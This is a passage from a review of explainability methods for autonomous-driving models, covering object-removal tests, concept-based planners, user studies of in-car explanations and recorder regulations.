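2. Google's Gemini removes one object and paints in a plausible background.
3. Alpamayo 1 plans several random paths for the original image and several for the edited one.
4. Average each set into one mean path and measure the distance between the two.

This gave 3,062 pairs of images. If *p*ₜ is waypoint *t* of the mean path for the original image, *q*ₜ the same waypoint for the edited image, and *T* the number of waypoints, the two measures are

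average shift = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖*p*ₜ − *q*ₜ‖ and final shift = ‖*p*_T − *q*_T‖

Both are in metres, so a result is easy to picture.

| Removed object | Number | Average shift | Final shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.66 m | 1.89 m |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.54 m | 1.45 m |
| Truck | 183 | 0.51 m | 1.42 m |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.48 m | 1.40 m |
| Person | 604 | 0.46 m | 1.32 m |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.40 m | 1.02 m |
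| Car | 1,566 | 0.35 m | 0.98 m |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.28 m | 0.76 m |

The shifts varied widely around these averages. Removing a car shifted the path by about 5 centimetres or less in a quarter of cases, but by 7.8 metres in one. The figures for hydrants and umbrellas come from very few objects. The study is an unfinished preprint, with the placeholder "X, Y m" where the average shift for buses should be.

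Traffic lights had a large effect for their size, and red lights had a larger effect than green ones. Removing a red light shifted the path by 0.76 metres on average and the final waypoint by 2.24 metres, compared with 0.23 and 0.67 metres for a green light. One would expect this of a model that stops at red lights. However, the program could identify the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights, and the red and green lights were in different scenes. Cars at red lights are usually standing still, which could itself make the planned path more sensitive to an edit. Changing the light's colour within one scene, as STEEX can, would better isolate the effect of colour.

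Larger objects tended to rank higher. The object with the largest effect in its scene covered 38,706 pixels on average, the second 13,932, and those ranked below fifth fewer than 5,000. A bus may well matter more than a distant car, but removing it also requires Gemini to fill in more of the image. Painting over an equally large area of empty street would help separate the two effects.

### Odd winners and unstable rankings

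Cars had the largest effect in 78 scenes, people in 48 and traffic lights in 41. These totals sound sensible, but some individual results do not. In one scene, the most influential object was a tennis racket. In other scenes, a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path, a ball-shaped roadside fixture ranked above a person crossing, and a traffic light whose signal was not visible to the camera ranked above a car directly in front. Panda and colleagues write that such cases seem to be the norm.

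Panda and colleagues ran the whole experiment three times with different random seeds, which change the paths Alpamayo 1 samples. Only about 6 per cent of objects kept their exact rank, so the tennis racket's first place may not mean that tennis rackets have an unusually strong effect on the model's steering.

| Across three seeds | Ranked by average shift | Ranked by final shift |
|---|---|---|
| All objects: same rank | 5.7% | 6.4% |
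| All objects: moved by at most two places | 34.1% | 35.2% |
| Top three: same rank | 14.6% | 16.0% |
| Top three: stayed in the top three | 39.7% | 39.5% |

(The paper's text gives 14.6 and 16 per cent as the share that stayed in the top three, which contradicts its own table.)

The rankings are more stable than chance would make them. If 15 objects were ranked at random, each would keep its rank across three runs only 0.4 per cent of the time. But the rankings are still far too unstable for an accident investigator. If she asked which object had changed the path most, a second run on the same scene and model could easily give a different answer with another seed.

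The instability may be even greater than measured, because the seeds vary only Alpamayo 1's sampling. Gemini could also have filled each gap in many plausible ways, but the study has only one edited image per object. The study also does not report how far the path shifts between two runs on the same unedited image, so it is unclear how many of the smaller shifts are noise.

Averaging over many objects reduces this noise, and Panda and colleagues consider the patterns for whole classes of objects reliable, but not the scores of individual objects. They also point out that a scene can contain several reasons to stop, such as a person on a crossing and two red lights. Removing just one of them then has little effect, so chance can easily change the ranking.

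Panda and colleagues draw a more doubtful conclusion from accuracy. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's for 49.3 per cent of objects, which they take as a sign that the model responds to the scene as a whole. But removals that affected accuracy at random would also give a figure of about half.

The experiment also differs from normal driving because Alpamayo 1 received only a single still image from the front camera, and the other cameras' images were blank. This input didn't show how fast a pedestrian was walking or what was beside the car. The painted backgrounds were meant to avoid out-of-distribution inputs, but blank images from all the other cameras are also very unusual. With so little information, the model may rely on whatever remains, including a roadside fixture.

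### What changed inside the model

Panda and colleagues also compared Alpamayo 1's internal activity on the original and edited images. The model has a vision encoder, a language model and a "trajectory expert" that turns the language model's output into a path. For each layer, the researchers computed 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two activity patterns, which is 0 if the patterns point in the same direction.

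In the language model, the difference stayed flat for the first 15 layers, then rose to about 0.06 for buses and 0.02 for trucks but stayed near zero for cars and bicycles. At the handoff to the trajectory expert, the median difference was 0.0002. The trajectory expert then amplified the differences by an average of 115 to 180 times, depending on the type of object.

Panda and colleagues classed the change at the handover as large or small for each removal, depending on whether it was above or below the median, and did the same for the change in the path's accuracy. Both changes were large in about a third of cases and small in another third. In 17 per cent, only the change at the handover was large. In the remaining 17 per cent, only the change in accuracy was large, and they infer that the object's influence took another route through the model. Sampling noise could also explain these cases,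 since it can alter a path without any change at the handover.

Finally, Panda and colleagues used the logit lens, which translates a layer's activity into the words it makes most likely. Removing a bus from the image hardly changed the probability of the word "bus", and sometimes raised it. They conclude that the model encodes the geometry and relations of a scene instead of labelled objects. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the logit lens was designed for language models and the model could represent buses in a form it does not detect. The researchers concede that their tools can show what changes between two runs, but not why, or which internal computations cause the path to shift.

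## Driving models that work with objects or concepts

Masking and editing test a finished driving model from outside, and the tester chooses which objects to hide. Some researchers instead build or train the model to use objects in its own computation. Others search a model's internal activity for units that correspond to concepts people can name.

### Selecting objects before deciding

Dequan Wang and colleagues (2019) published object-centric policies that detect objects, select the most critical ones, and compute the driving action from their features. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) criticize this approach in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* for neglecting the rest of the scene, and their network uses both the critical objects and the rest of the scene.

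1. An object detector, trained beforehand and then frozen, proposes objects in the image.
2. A second branch condenses the whole image into a coarse grid of scene features.
3. A selector scores each object from its own features and the scene features, and keeps the top ten.
4. The final layers use these ten, together with the scene features, to output four possible actions and 21 possible reasons.

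The reasons include "traffic light is green", "obstacle: person" and "no lane on the left". The network makes a yes-or-no prediction for each one, so at the invented crossing it could output both the red light and the pedestrian as reasons. The human labels for actions and reasons come from Xu and colleagues' own dataset, BDD-OIA, which Zhu and colleagues later used for SNNA.

During training, the network minimises (error in the actions) + *λ* × (error in the reasons). The F1 scores below measure how well its outputs match the human labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

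| Weight of the reasons, *λ* | All actions | Left turns and lane changes | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.675 | 0.419 | – |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.504 | 0.329 |
| 0.1 | 0.709 | 0.562 | 0.371 |
| 1 | 0.734 | 0.630 | 0.422 |

Learning to predict the reasons made the network's actions more accurate, most of all for moves to the left, which had relatively few examples. The predicted reasons are much less accurate than the actions. Their F1 score falls to 0.208 when each of the 21 reasons counts equally, because the network does badly on the rare ones.

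The network also computes its actions and reasons in parallel rather than deriving the action from the reason, so it could correctly output "traffic light" while stopping for something else. To test whether the two are linked, an engineer would have to change the light in the image and check whether both outputs change.

Xu and colleagues did test whether the selected objects matter, by changing what the final layers receive.

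| Information used | Actions | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Scene features only | 0.704 | 0.419 |
| Scene features and ten random objects | 0.709 | 0.413 |
| Scene features and the top five objects | 0.720 | 0.416 |
| Scene features and the top ten objects | 0.734 | 0.422 |
| Wang and colleagues' selector, retrained | 0.711 | 0.406 |

Using the selector instead of choosing objects at random raises the score for actions by 0.025 and the score for reasons by less than 0.01. The selector therefore helps on average, but most of the performance does not depend on it. The scene features cover the whole image, so a pedestrian outside the top ten objects can still affect the decision, even though a display of the ten boxes would not show her.

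Other designs rank parts of the scene by attention. The attentional bottleneck (2020) highlights the most-attended parts of a bird's-eye view, and PlanT (2022) ranks the surrounding vehicles. Such rankings need testing, because Kim and Canny found that more than half of the high-attention regions in their network had no significant effect on the steering. The test is unusually clean if a planner receives its scene as a list of objects, because an engineer can delete one object and plan again without replacing it in an image with a grey box or a painted background.

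### Training attention to fall on objects

A model that works on pixels can also learn to produce object-shaped maps. Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, worked with CIL++, which turns three camera images, the car's speed and a navigation command into steering and acceleration. They report that its attention maps were far from readable even when it drove perfectly. They therefore added a second term to its training loss:

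attention loss = Σⱼ *M*ⱼ log(*M*ⱼ / *A*ⱼ)

Here *A*ⱼ is the average attention that image patch *j* receives in the last attention layer. *M*ⱼ is that patch's share of a mask covering nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road edges. The loss is zero when the attention and the mask have the same distribution. The model needs the masks only during training.

The table shows results in the CARLA simulator. The infraction score is 1 for a drive without infractions.

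| Training data | Routes finished, without and with the attention loss | Infraction score, without and with |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | 41% and 79% | 0.77 and 0.92 |
| 55 hours | 70% and 73% | 0.51 and 0.70 |

The two rows come from different towns and follow different test rules, so results can only be compared within a row. With just four hours of data, the share of finished routes rose from 16 to 65 per cent. With 55 hours, that gain was smaller than the variation between runs, but the model still committed clearly fewer infractions.

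The attention loss therefore changed the model's driving as well as its maps. But it also made the maps harder to trust as explanations, because the model was trained to give them a particular shape. Suppose that, leaving lane markings aside, a parked van covers 15 patches, a pedestrian 4 and a red light 1. The loss is lowest when the van receives 75 per cent of the attention and the light 5 per cent, however much each affects the braking, so the map would look equally sensible if the model ignored the light's colour.

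Information can also travel between patches in the earlier layers, so attention on the pedestrian's patch in the last layer may pick up information from elsewhere in the image. Porres and colleagues compare the maps only by eye, so the maps' fidelity remains untested.

A rival method in the same experiments multiplies the camera image by a predicted mask to remove everything outside it before the image reaches the driving model. This gives a firmer guarantee than the attention loss, because the model cannot respond to anything the mask removes, whether that is a billboard or a pedestrian removed by mistake. When trained on 14 hours of data, the model finished 66 per cent of routes, fewer than with the attention loss but more than with neither method.

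### Simpler maps and fewer causes

The Nagoya group that scored objects by masking them has also tried to build object-level explanations into training. In *Toward Explainable End-to-End Driving Models via Simplified Objectification Constraints*, Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues argue that a map that highlights many objects can deceive viewers. If a distant car causes the network's mistake but the map also highlights a nearby car, a viewer may notice only the nearby one and approve.

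They add two branches to a driving network. The first learns to outline all the objects in the scene. The second gives each object a score, which is the overlap between its box and the bright area of the network's attention map:

score = area shared by the box and the bright area / area covered by either

Training then rewards a large standard deviation among the scores of the top 70 per cent of objects, so that a few objects stand out.

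Training with this formula favours a map that marks a single cause, even if the car would stop for either of two pedestrians. Suppose that two pedestrians with boxes of the same size are crossing near a parked van, and the van drops out because it has the lowest score. If the map marks both pedestrians exactly, each box makes up half of the bright area, so both score 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0, the worst possible value. If the map marks only one, the scores are 1 and 0, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the best possible value. The term has a weight of only 0.02, against 1 for the driving actions, so its influence may be small in practice.

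Zhang and colleagues also introduced a useful test with people. Five participants rated the maps without knowing the network's predictions, and the researchers calculated

deceptive level = average rating when the network is wrong / average rating when it is right

An explanation that convinces people whether or not the network is right does badly on this measure. The new maps had a lower deceptive level than those of three comparison networks, including one without added branches. The measure is more informative than asking people which maps they like, but it still measures persuasibility.

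Zhang and colleagues base their case for fidelity on the model's design, in which the features shown in the map feed directly into the prediction. That is also how many attention maps that mark irrelevant regions work. When Zhang and colleagues added only the outlining branch, the share of the map that fell on objects did not increase, which shows that a network can learn about objects without its map changing accordingly. They suspect that the early layers did the outlining, while the map shows the last layer.

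Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues (2024), in *CROCODILE*, move the constraint to an extra stage before the network learns to drive.

1. Cut the largest object out of a street image and compute its features on its own.
2. Compute the features of the whole image and take those inside the object's box.
3. Train the network to make the two sets of features similar.
4. Train it to keep the cut-out's features different from those of a box shifted off the object.

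The network then learns the driving task from action labels alone. Five people gave its maps an average rating of 3.44 out of 5, compared with 2.48 without this stage and 2.70 for a network with the earlier outlining branch.

Its driving predictions became less accurate the longer this stage lasted. This suggests that the method changes what the network uses, not only how its map looks. One possible cause is that a car's features now contain less information about its surroundings, although whether the car blocks the way depends on its lane. Choosing the largest object may also do harm. Zhang and colleagues reason that it is usually the nearest and so matters most, but a traffic light is rarely the largest object in a street.

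### Pushing attention towards one vehicle

These methods reshape attention during training, when much else in the network also changes. In *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (August 2026), Nagendra Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen changed only the attention in an already trained model, Alpamayo-R1, which writes a rationale and then plans 6.4 seconds of driving.

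1. A detector finds the vehicle ahead in the front camera's image.
2. A program works out which of the model's image tokens cover that vehicle.
3. In the last eight of the model's 36 attention layers, the program adds a number *λ* of up to 4 to the raw attention score of each of these tokens.
4. The model plans the path with and without this addition, using the same random seed.

The network exponentiates the raw scores and rescales the results to sum to 1. Adding 4 to a token's score therefore multiplies its weight by e⁴, about 55, before the rescaling. If the vehicle had 1 per cent of the attention before, it would now have about 36 per cent.

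Across 50 computer-generated lane-change scenes, the largest addition shifted the path by 17 centimetres on average. The maximum sideways shift averaged 38 centimetres and reached about 140 in one scene. Smaller additions produced smaller shifts, and adding zero left the path unchanged.

In a test on five scenes, boosting the first eight layers moved the path by 2.0 centimetres, boosting the last eight moved it by 16.7 centimetres, and boosting all 36 moved it by 67.6 centimetres. An attention map drawn from the early layers of this model would therefore explain little about its path.

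The experiment shows that attention in the late layers influences the path, which a map alone cannot show. But the influence is small compared with the model's own randomness. Changing the random seed moved the path by 3.23 metres on average, about 30 times as far as the added attention did in the same scenes.

It is also unclear whether the vehicle itself caused the shift. Boosting a patch of empty road or another vehicle by the same amount might have moved the path just as far. Nagendra Prasad and colleagues call this comparison the most important missing experiment and do not claim that the effect is specific to the vehicle.

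The planned path tended to move towards the vehicle that received more attention. This observation comes mainly from inspecting the paths, but it is a reason not to read attention as caution. The car may not be giving more room to a pedestrian who is highlighted on an attention map.

Alpamayo-R1's written rationale never changed, but the experiment did not test whether the text is robust to such interference. According to the program's log, the added numbers never reached the part of the model that writes the text, because of how that part handles attention.

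### Deciding from named quantities

An engineer can also build a concept bottleneck into the network, so that it first estimates a fixed set of named concepts and then computes the action from these estimates alone. Two early driving systems, by Chen and colleagues in 2015 and Sauer and colleagues in 2018, come close to this design. According to Zhang and colleagues, both systems estimated quantities such as the curvature of the lane and the distance to the vehicle ahead, and computed the steering angle from those.

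Here the named values produce the action, unlike the reasons in Xu and colleagues' network. At the invented crossing, the brake score could follow the formula from the gradient example, 0.8*l* + 0.8*p* − 0.7*lp*, where *l* and *p* are now the model's estimates for "red light" and "pedestrian on the crossing".

To find out whether the car would have stopped without the red light, an engineer can set *l* to 0 and read off 0.8, without editing a photograph.

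The estimates can still be wrong, or respond to something other than what their names suggest. Shi and colleagues' semantic attribution, which identifies both what mattered and where it was, exposed this problem in a network that also braked for red circles added to the view. "Traffic light" would have been too specific a name for what that network had learned. A bottleneck concept called "red light" could have the same flaw, and changing the value of *l* by hand would not reveal it.

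A bottleneck also passes perception errors to later stages. Suppose the light is green and the network overlooks the pedestrian. Both estimates are 0, the brake score is 0, and no later stage has access to the image in which she is visible. This long-standing weakness of pipelines is one reason why Xu and colleagues' network, which keeps its scene features, may drive better than one that decides from listed objects alone. When they removed the scene features, the F1 score for actions fell from 0.734 to 0.605.

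A fixed vocabulary causes a similar problem for things it doesn't name. Xu and colleagues give the example of a broken tree limb in the road and suggest adding such cases to the list of reasons over time. This helps only after someone has thought of the case or a car has encountered it.

### Finding concepts inside a planner

Motzkus and Bernhard do not choose the concepts in advance. They extract features from the planner GTRS and name them afterwards.

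1. Record the model's internal activity for each candidate path, just before the layers that score it.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder to rebuild this activity from 256 features, with no more than 64 active at once.
3. Find the scenes that activate each feature most strongly, group features that tend to be active together, and name the groups by looking at those scenes.
4. Replace one feature's value with its average and measure how much each of the planner's scores changes.

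The last step gives the influence of feature *i* on score *h*:

influence = average of |*f*ₕ(*z*) − *f*ₕ(*z* with *z*ᵢ at its average)|

Here *z* is the list of all feature values and *f*ₕ(*z*) is the resulting score. This method applies object masking to concepts, so it has the same problem with redundant causes. Motzkus and Bernhard think the features for a car ahead contain partly redundant information. Replacing these features one at a time may therefore understate their combined importance.

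The features also separate what the model has detected from how it uses that information. In one scene, a feature that responds to yellow road markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the path the planner chose, which went straight on. A display showing only which features were active would have suggested that the markings supported the decision.

A further check supports the name "car ahead" for one group of features. These features influenced the collision scores much more for candidate paths that would probably hit the car in front than for safe paths. Many other features have no clear meaning, and Motzkus and Bernhard think a complete dictionary of names is generally unachievable.

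### Switching off three features

Unlike most of the methods so far, this one also led to a correction. Motzkus and Bernhard chose three features, set them to zero in every scene, and retested the planner on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark where higher scores are better.

| Measure | All features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
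| Avoiding collisions it would cause | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Obeying traffic lights | 0.9987 | 0.9989 |
| Progress along the route | 0.638 | 0.538 |

Inserting the autoencoder had lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.496, since it does not rebuild the model's activity perfectly. The correction raised the score above its original level without retraining. But the planner made about a sixth less progress, and its new paths were generally more cautious.

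The choice of autoencoder alone can change the score considerably. A version with 1,024 features scored 0.552 with nothing switched off, better than the original planner, while one with 128 features scored only 0.418. Part of the improvement might therefore come from disturbing the planner in a way that happens to help. Switching off several random sets of three features would show how likely that is.

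The features' names also played little part in the correction. Motzkus and Bernhard picked the first feature because it had a negative influence on several scores, and the other two because they correlated closely with it and had a marked influence of their own. The correction did not target the fault they had explained, in which a car ahead affects the traffic-light score. Because they did not identify a mistaken concept, an engineer learns that the planner scores better without these three features, but not why.

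## What passengers and engineers gain from these explanations

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person who sees it. Experiments have measured whether people like an explanation, whether it makes them trust the car, and whether it helps them perform a task better, such as predicting the model's next decision, finding a fault or taking over in time. Liking and trust can rise while performance falls, or the reverse, though researchers often treat them as signs of better performance.

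*To Explain or Not to Explain* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulator experiment by Koo and colleagues in which drivers heard voice alerts about what the car was doing, why, or both. The drivers preferred hearing only the reason. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also gave them more negative feelings.

A display can also lower drivers' trust while improving their performance. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) cites a study by Helldin and colleagues that showed drivers the automation's uncertainty as a row of bars. The drivers trusted the automation less but took control sooner, a benefit that measuring trust alone would have missed.

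### Predicting a classifier from its saliency maps

The best-controlled user studies of saliency maps used image classifiers. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) showed 64 people how a network had classified some photographs, then asked them to predict whether it would recognise the object in a similar new one. People who saw saliency maps were right about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for those who did not. The maps helped people notice some features the network responded to, but did little to help them predict its output.

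*HIVE* (2022) tested Grad-CAM and three other methods with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people more inclined to believe the classifier even when it was wrong, and people could not reliably use them to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues (2022) had 1,150 people study a classifier's decisions with or without attribution maps and then predict its decisions on new images. The maps helped people discover that a classifier relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves, but did not help them understand why a network had failed on ordinary photographs.

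Both results are consistent with the limits of a marked region, which can show that a network relies on the wrong part of the image but cannot show that it uses the wrong property of the right object.

The closest equivalent for driving is the experiment in which OCTET's altered street scenes helped volunteers find a planted fault, but no group in it used saliency maps. Nobody seems to have given engineers a driving model's heat maps and counted how many faults they found. The case for heat maps as a debugging tool therefore rests on individual examples and on studies of classifiers built for tasks other than driving.

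### When passengers want an explanation

Shen and colleagues showed 18 people, mostly college students, 38 short driving clips online and asked them to imagine being passengers. The clips had no explanations. After each clip, participants rated from 1 to 10 how necessary an explanation would be.

The average rating ranged from 2.3 to 8.2 depending on the clip. Participants also disagreed about individual clips, with a typical spread of about 3 points around the average. They agreed most about a clip with a sudden brake and least about one in which the car gradually sped up. Aggressive drivers gave ratings 18 per cent lower than cautious drivers did.

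| Type of clip | Correlation with the need for an explanation |
|---|---|
| Near-crash | 0.18 |
| Merging or changing lanes | 0.12 |
| Slowing down | 0.11 |
| Pedestrians | 0.02 |
| Stop sign | 0.01 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that near-crashes make an explanation highly necessary. Near-crashes rank first in the table, but a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings. The type of scene is therefore a weak predictor of whether a particular passenger wants an explanation.

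Participants also ranked four written formats, which gave the action with or without a reason, in the first or third person. Their preferences differed significantly in only 16 of the 38 clips, so no format suited every situation.

The study's evidence about trust is weaker. Participants said where they would sit in an ordinary car, in a self-driving car, and in a self-driving car with explanations. Of those who changed seats when the imagined self-driving car had explanations, 83 per cent did so because they felt more relaxed. That figure covers only some of the 18 participants, none of whom had experienced an explanation during the clips.

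Near-crashes also leave very little time to take in an explanation. *What and When to Explain?* (Kim, Yeo and colleagues, 2023) tested displays with passengers in real vehicles and suggests using an estimate of traffic risk to decide when to show an explanation, particularly when passengers are overwhelmed with information.

Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose a different trigger for explanations. When the car slows for a pedestrian, an explanation is redundant if the driver has already seen her but could be critical for safety if not. The car would need to track the driver's gaze to tell which is the case, and no one has yet tested the proposal with explanations in a moving car.

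Passengers' preferences also depend on whether they are busy with another task. *Enhancing passenger vehicle interaction* reports that passengers who were not doing another task had a better experience with explanations than without, and rated speech above visual displays. For passengers who were busy, explanations that combined several channels were worse than none. These results concern passengers' experience, not how well they understood the car.

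### Spoken reasons that hide or reveal mistakes

Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving*, compared vague and specific spoken explanations. Wearing virtual-reality headsets, 39 participants took rides of about four to five minutes each in a driving simulator. On the vague ride, the voice called every traffic light a "traffic sign" and every car, bicycle or motorbike a "vehicle". On the specific ride, it named the type of road user and the colour of the light. One of the 22 specific explanations wrongly called a car a van.

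*A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) adds a ride on which 12 of the 24 explanations were wrong, for example by calling a pedestrian a cyclist. Both papers have 39 participants and report identical averages for the two rides they share, so they appear to describe one experiment and should not count as independent evidence. The first three rows below are averages on a scale from 1 to 7. The last row is the average number of times participants pressed a button to signal that they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

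| | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Vague explanations and mostly correct specific ones led to nearly the same feelings of safety and anxiety. The safety scores differed by 0.04 points, which is not statistically significant, although the 2024 paper's abstract presents the vague explanations as making people feel less safe. Frequent errors had a clear effect, and anxiety was significantly higher on the third ride than on either of the others.

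The wish to take over is harder to interpret. In the 2023 analysis, participants wanted to take over significantly more when explanations were specific than when they were vague, even though only one of the specific explanations was wrong. One participant wrote that some of the car's decisions and explanations did not match what they would have done. More detail may give passengers more to disagree with. Yet their wish to take over did not rise significantly when the number of errors went from one to twelve.

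The car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride, so the mistakes never affected its driving and the extra anxiety was, in that sense, unnecessary. But a real car that often mistook pedestrians for cyclists might misjudge how they would move, and a passenger would have good reason to worry. Vague wording would keep her calm by hiding these mistakes, and a developer who compared only anxiety scores would count that as a success.

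Neither paper includes a ride without explanations, so the experiment cannot show that explanations made people feel safer. Omeiza and colleagues left out such a ride because they were studying the level of detail in explanations, and because earlier research had found that even placebo explanations with no useful information have positive effects. If so, higher trust is poor evidence that a passenger has learned anything about the car.

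The car also followed a predefined path. A separate program generated the spoken reasons, partly from the simulator's record of the scene, and the researchers edited them. The results show how passengers react to different wording, but they are weak evidence of how passengers would react to a heat map or whether they could learn from one.

### Explanations that contradict the scene

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested wrong explanations on a larger group. They showed 232 people simulated drives online, each lasting 10 to 30 seconds, with explanations as text on the dashboard and as speech. Every participant saw nine scenes in three versions. When the car braked for a pedestrian, for example, the explanations were:

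- correct: the car is braking because a pedestrian is crossing
- wrong reason: the car is braking because a cyclist is crossing
- wrong action and reason: the car is merging right because a cyclist is crossing

The car drove identically in all three versions. Kaufman and colleagues dropped three of their 27 scenes because the driving in them was not perfect. These results come from the other 24, with ratings from 0 to 10.

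| | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in its driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car in this situation | 37% | 24% | 16% |

All the differences between the three versions were statistically significant. The most surprising result is in the third row, because people rated the same driving each time. Confidence in the driving fell by a further 0.45 points when acting on the wrong statement would have caused an accident.

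The size of these effects may not carry over to real passengers. The participants were 24 years old on average, some were students taking part for course credit, and nobody was in a moving car. Each person also saw the same scene with a correct explanation and two wrong ones, which made the errors easier to notice than they would be on a single ride.

Anyone watching the road could spot these errors because the explanations contradicted the scene. A false explanation that fits the scene would be much harder to notice. For example, the explanation might give a visible red light as the reason for a stop that was caused by rain. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study of explainable AI in which non-experts tended to miss wrong explanations and believed the system.

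Passengers would probably rate a faithful explanation poorly if it exposed a real fault, such as braking for parked vans. Developers can therefore use passenger ratings to remove explanations that contradict what is visible, but not to determine which explanations accurately describe the model.

### More information and slower reactions

Most of this evidence about passengers consists of ratings and stated preferences. Even the button presses in the Oxford simulator recorded how participants felt. Some other studies measured what people did, though mostly with drivers who had to take over from the automation.

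*Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019) compared three levels of information about the situation. Average trust was 27.8 for drivers given none, 30.6 for those given some and 31.3 for those given the most. When a stopped car appeared ahead, drivers given the most information waited longer to take control than those given some, and got closer to the car before changing lanes. The paper treats this delay as a sign of trust, but a late lane change also leaves less room for error.

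Wang's *Designing Explainable In-vehicle Interfaces for Conditionally Automated Driving* found a similar conflict in a simulator study, also with 39 participants. Drivers preferred more information, but it may have slowed their response to hazards.

More information does not always slow people down. *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations* measured how long 82 people took, and how many errors they made, when handling urgent takeovers in a simulator with different combinations of visual displays, text and sound. Explanations that used two types of display were more effective than those that used one. This may be because repeating a message in a second form helps a driver notice it without adding more facts to process, but these studies differ in too many ways to confirm this.

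Combining several forms also makes it harder to tell which one helped. Luo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *What's Happening*, gave simulator passengers a view of the traffic from above, a map, written text and a voice assistant. They tested ordinary driving, low visibility and emergency braking, and report that trust rose by over 8 per cent on average and by about 30 per cent in ordinary driving. If all three conditions counted equally and trust started at similar levels in each, a 30 per cent gain in one would leave no average gain in the other two. The system may therefore have helped least in the emergencies for which Shen and colleagues' participants most wanted explanations.

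These experiments give developers a reason to measure reactions as well as preferences. But none of them used heat maps, so they cannot show whether a saliency map would slow a driver down.

### Do object displays serve people better?

Passengers would plausibly rather see objects than pixels, and the Nagoya group's participants rated object scores above heat maps. But most in-car displays that mark objects only show what the car has detected. They are not object-level explanations, because they don't score each object's effect on the decision. At the crossing, such a display would mark the light, the pedestrian and the van alike, even though the van has no effect on the braking.

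This kind of display can still be useful. A coloured outline around a pedestrian shows passengers that the car has detected the pedestrian, which may be all they want to know. Colley and colleagues (2021) studied overlays that coloured each part of the scene by type. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments*, the overlay improved situational awareness (people's grasp of what was happening around them) but did not change their trust or mental effort.

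*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments* describes another comparison, in which adding the car's planned path to the display of detected objects increased trust, while adding the predicted paths of other road users increased mental effort. The planned path shows the passenger what the car will do next, but again doesn't explain why.

Attention and understanding are harder to improve than ratings. *Effects of Augmented-Reality-Based Assisting Interfaces on Drivers' Object-wise Situational Awareness* (2022) highlighted individual cars and pedestrians in a simulator, tracked drivers' eyes and asked them questions about the scene. Highlighting significantly changed how long drivers looked at one pedestrian in light traffic, but not in heavy traffic, where drivers might need more help finding her.

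How long drivers looked at an object was only weakly correlated with how accurately they answered questions about it. The correlation was 0.12, so viewing time accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in accuracy. A display that draws a driver's eye to the right object may still leave the driver unable to say what that object was doing.

Kim and colleagues come closest to making the comparison needed to settle the question. Their passengers rode in real vehicles while mixed-reality equipment overlaid the car's perception, its attention, or both on their view of the road. Showing the car's perception improved ratings of usability, trust, safety and situational awareness without adding mental effort, even though it did not explain why the car behaved as it did.

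That result supports showing passengers what the car perceives. It does not show that object scores work better than saliency maps, because a perception display does not show how much each object contributed to the decision. The benefits were also self-reported, so passengers may have felt better informed without being better able to predict the car.

No study seems to have given passengers in a moving car a heat map and an object-level explanation of the same decisions and then tested what they understood. After the car stops at a crossing, for example, researchers could ask passengers whether it would also have stopped if the light had been green, then check the answer by running the driving model on the scene with a green light. The test would need to include decisions caused by something that no object list contains, such as a shadow, because heat maps might explain those decisions better.

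## What regulators ask for

Authorities that approve automated vehicles want evidence that a vehicle is safe and a record of what it did. They rarely ask why a driving model made a particular decision. Neither the performance requirements in the EU's 2022 approval rules nor the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 mentions saliency maps, LIME or object-level explanations. A manufacturer could still submit heat maps as part of its evidence, and the authority would have to judge how useful they were.

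Papers often give regulation as a reason to develop explanation methods, but the demands they cite do not always come from a regulator. For example, the Molly problem for accident investigators comes from the UN telecommunications agency, which does not approve cars.

### What the recorders store

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed within a lane. It came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations treaty record (2020) lists 57 parties. Cars approved under it need a recorder called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD). According to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, the responsible UN working party agreed that the recorder should help authorities monitor safety and establish when the automated system was in control. Others may use the data to settle liability, but that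 is not its main purpose.

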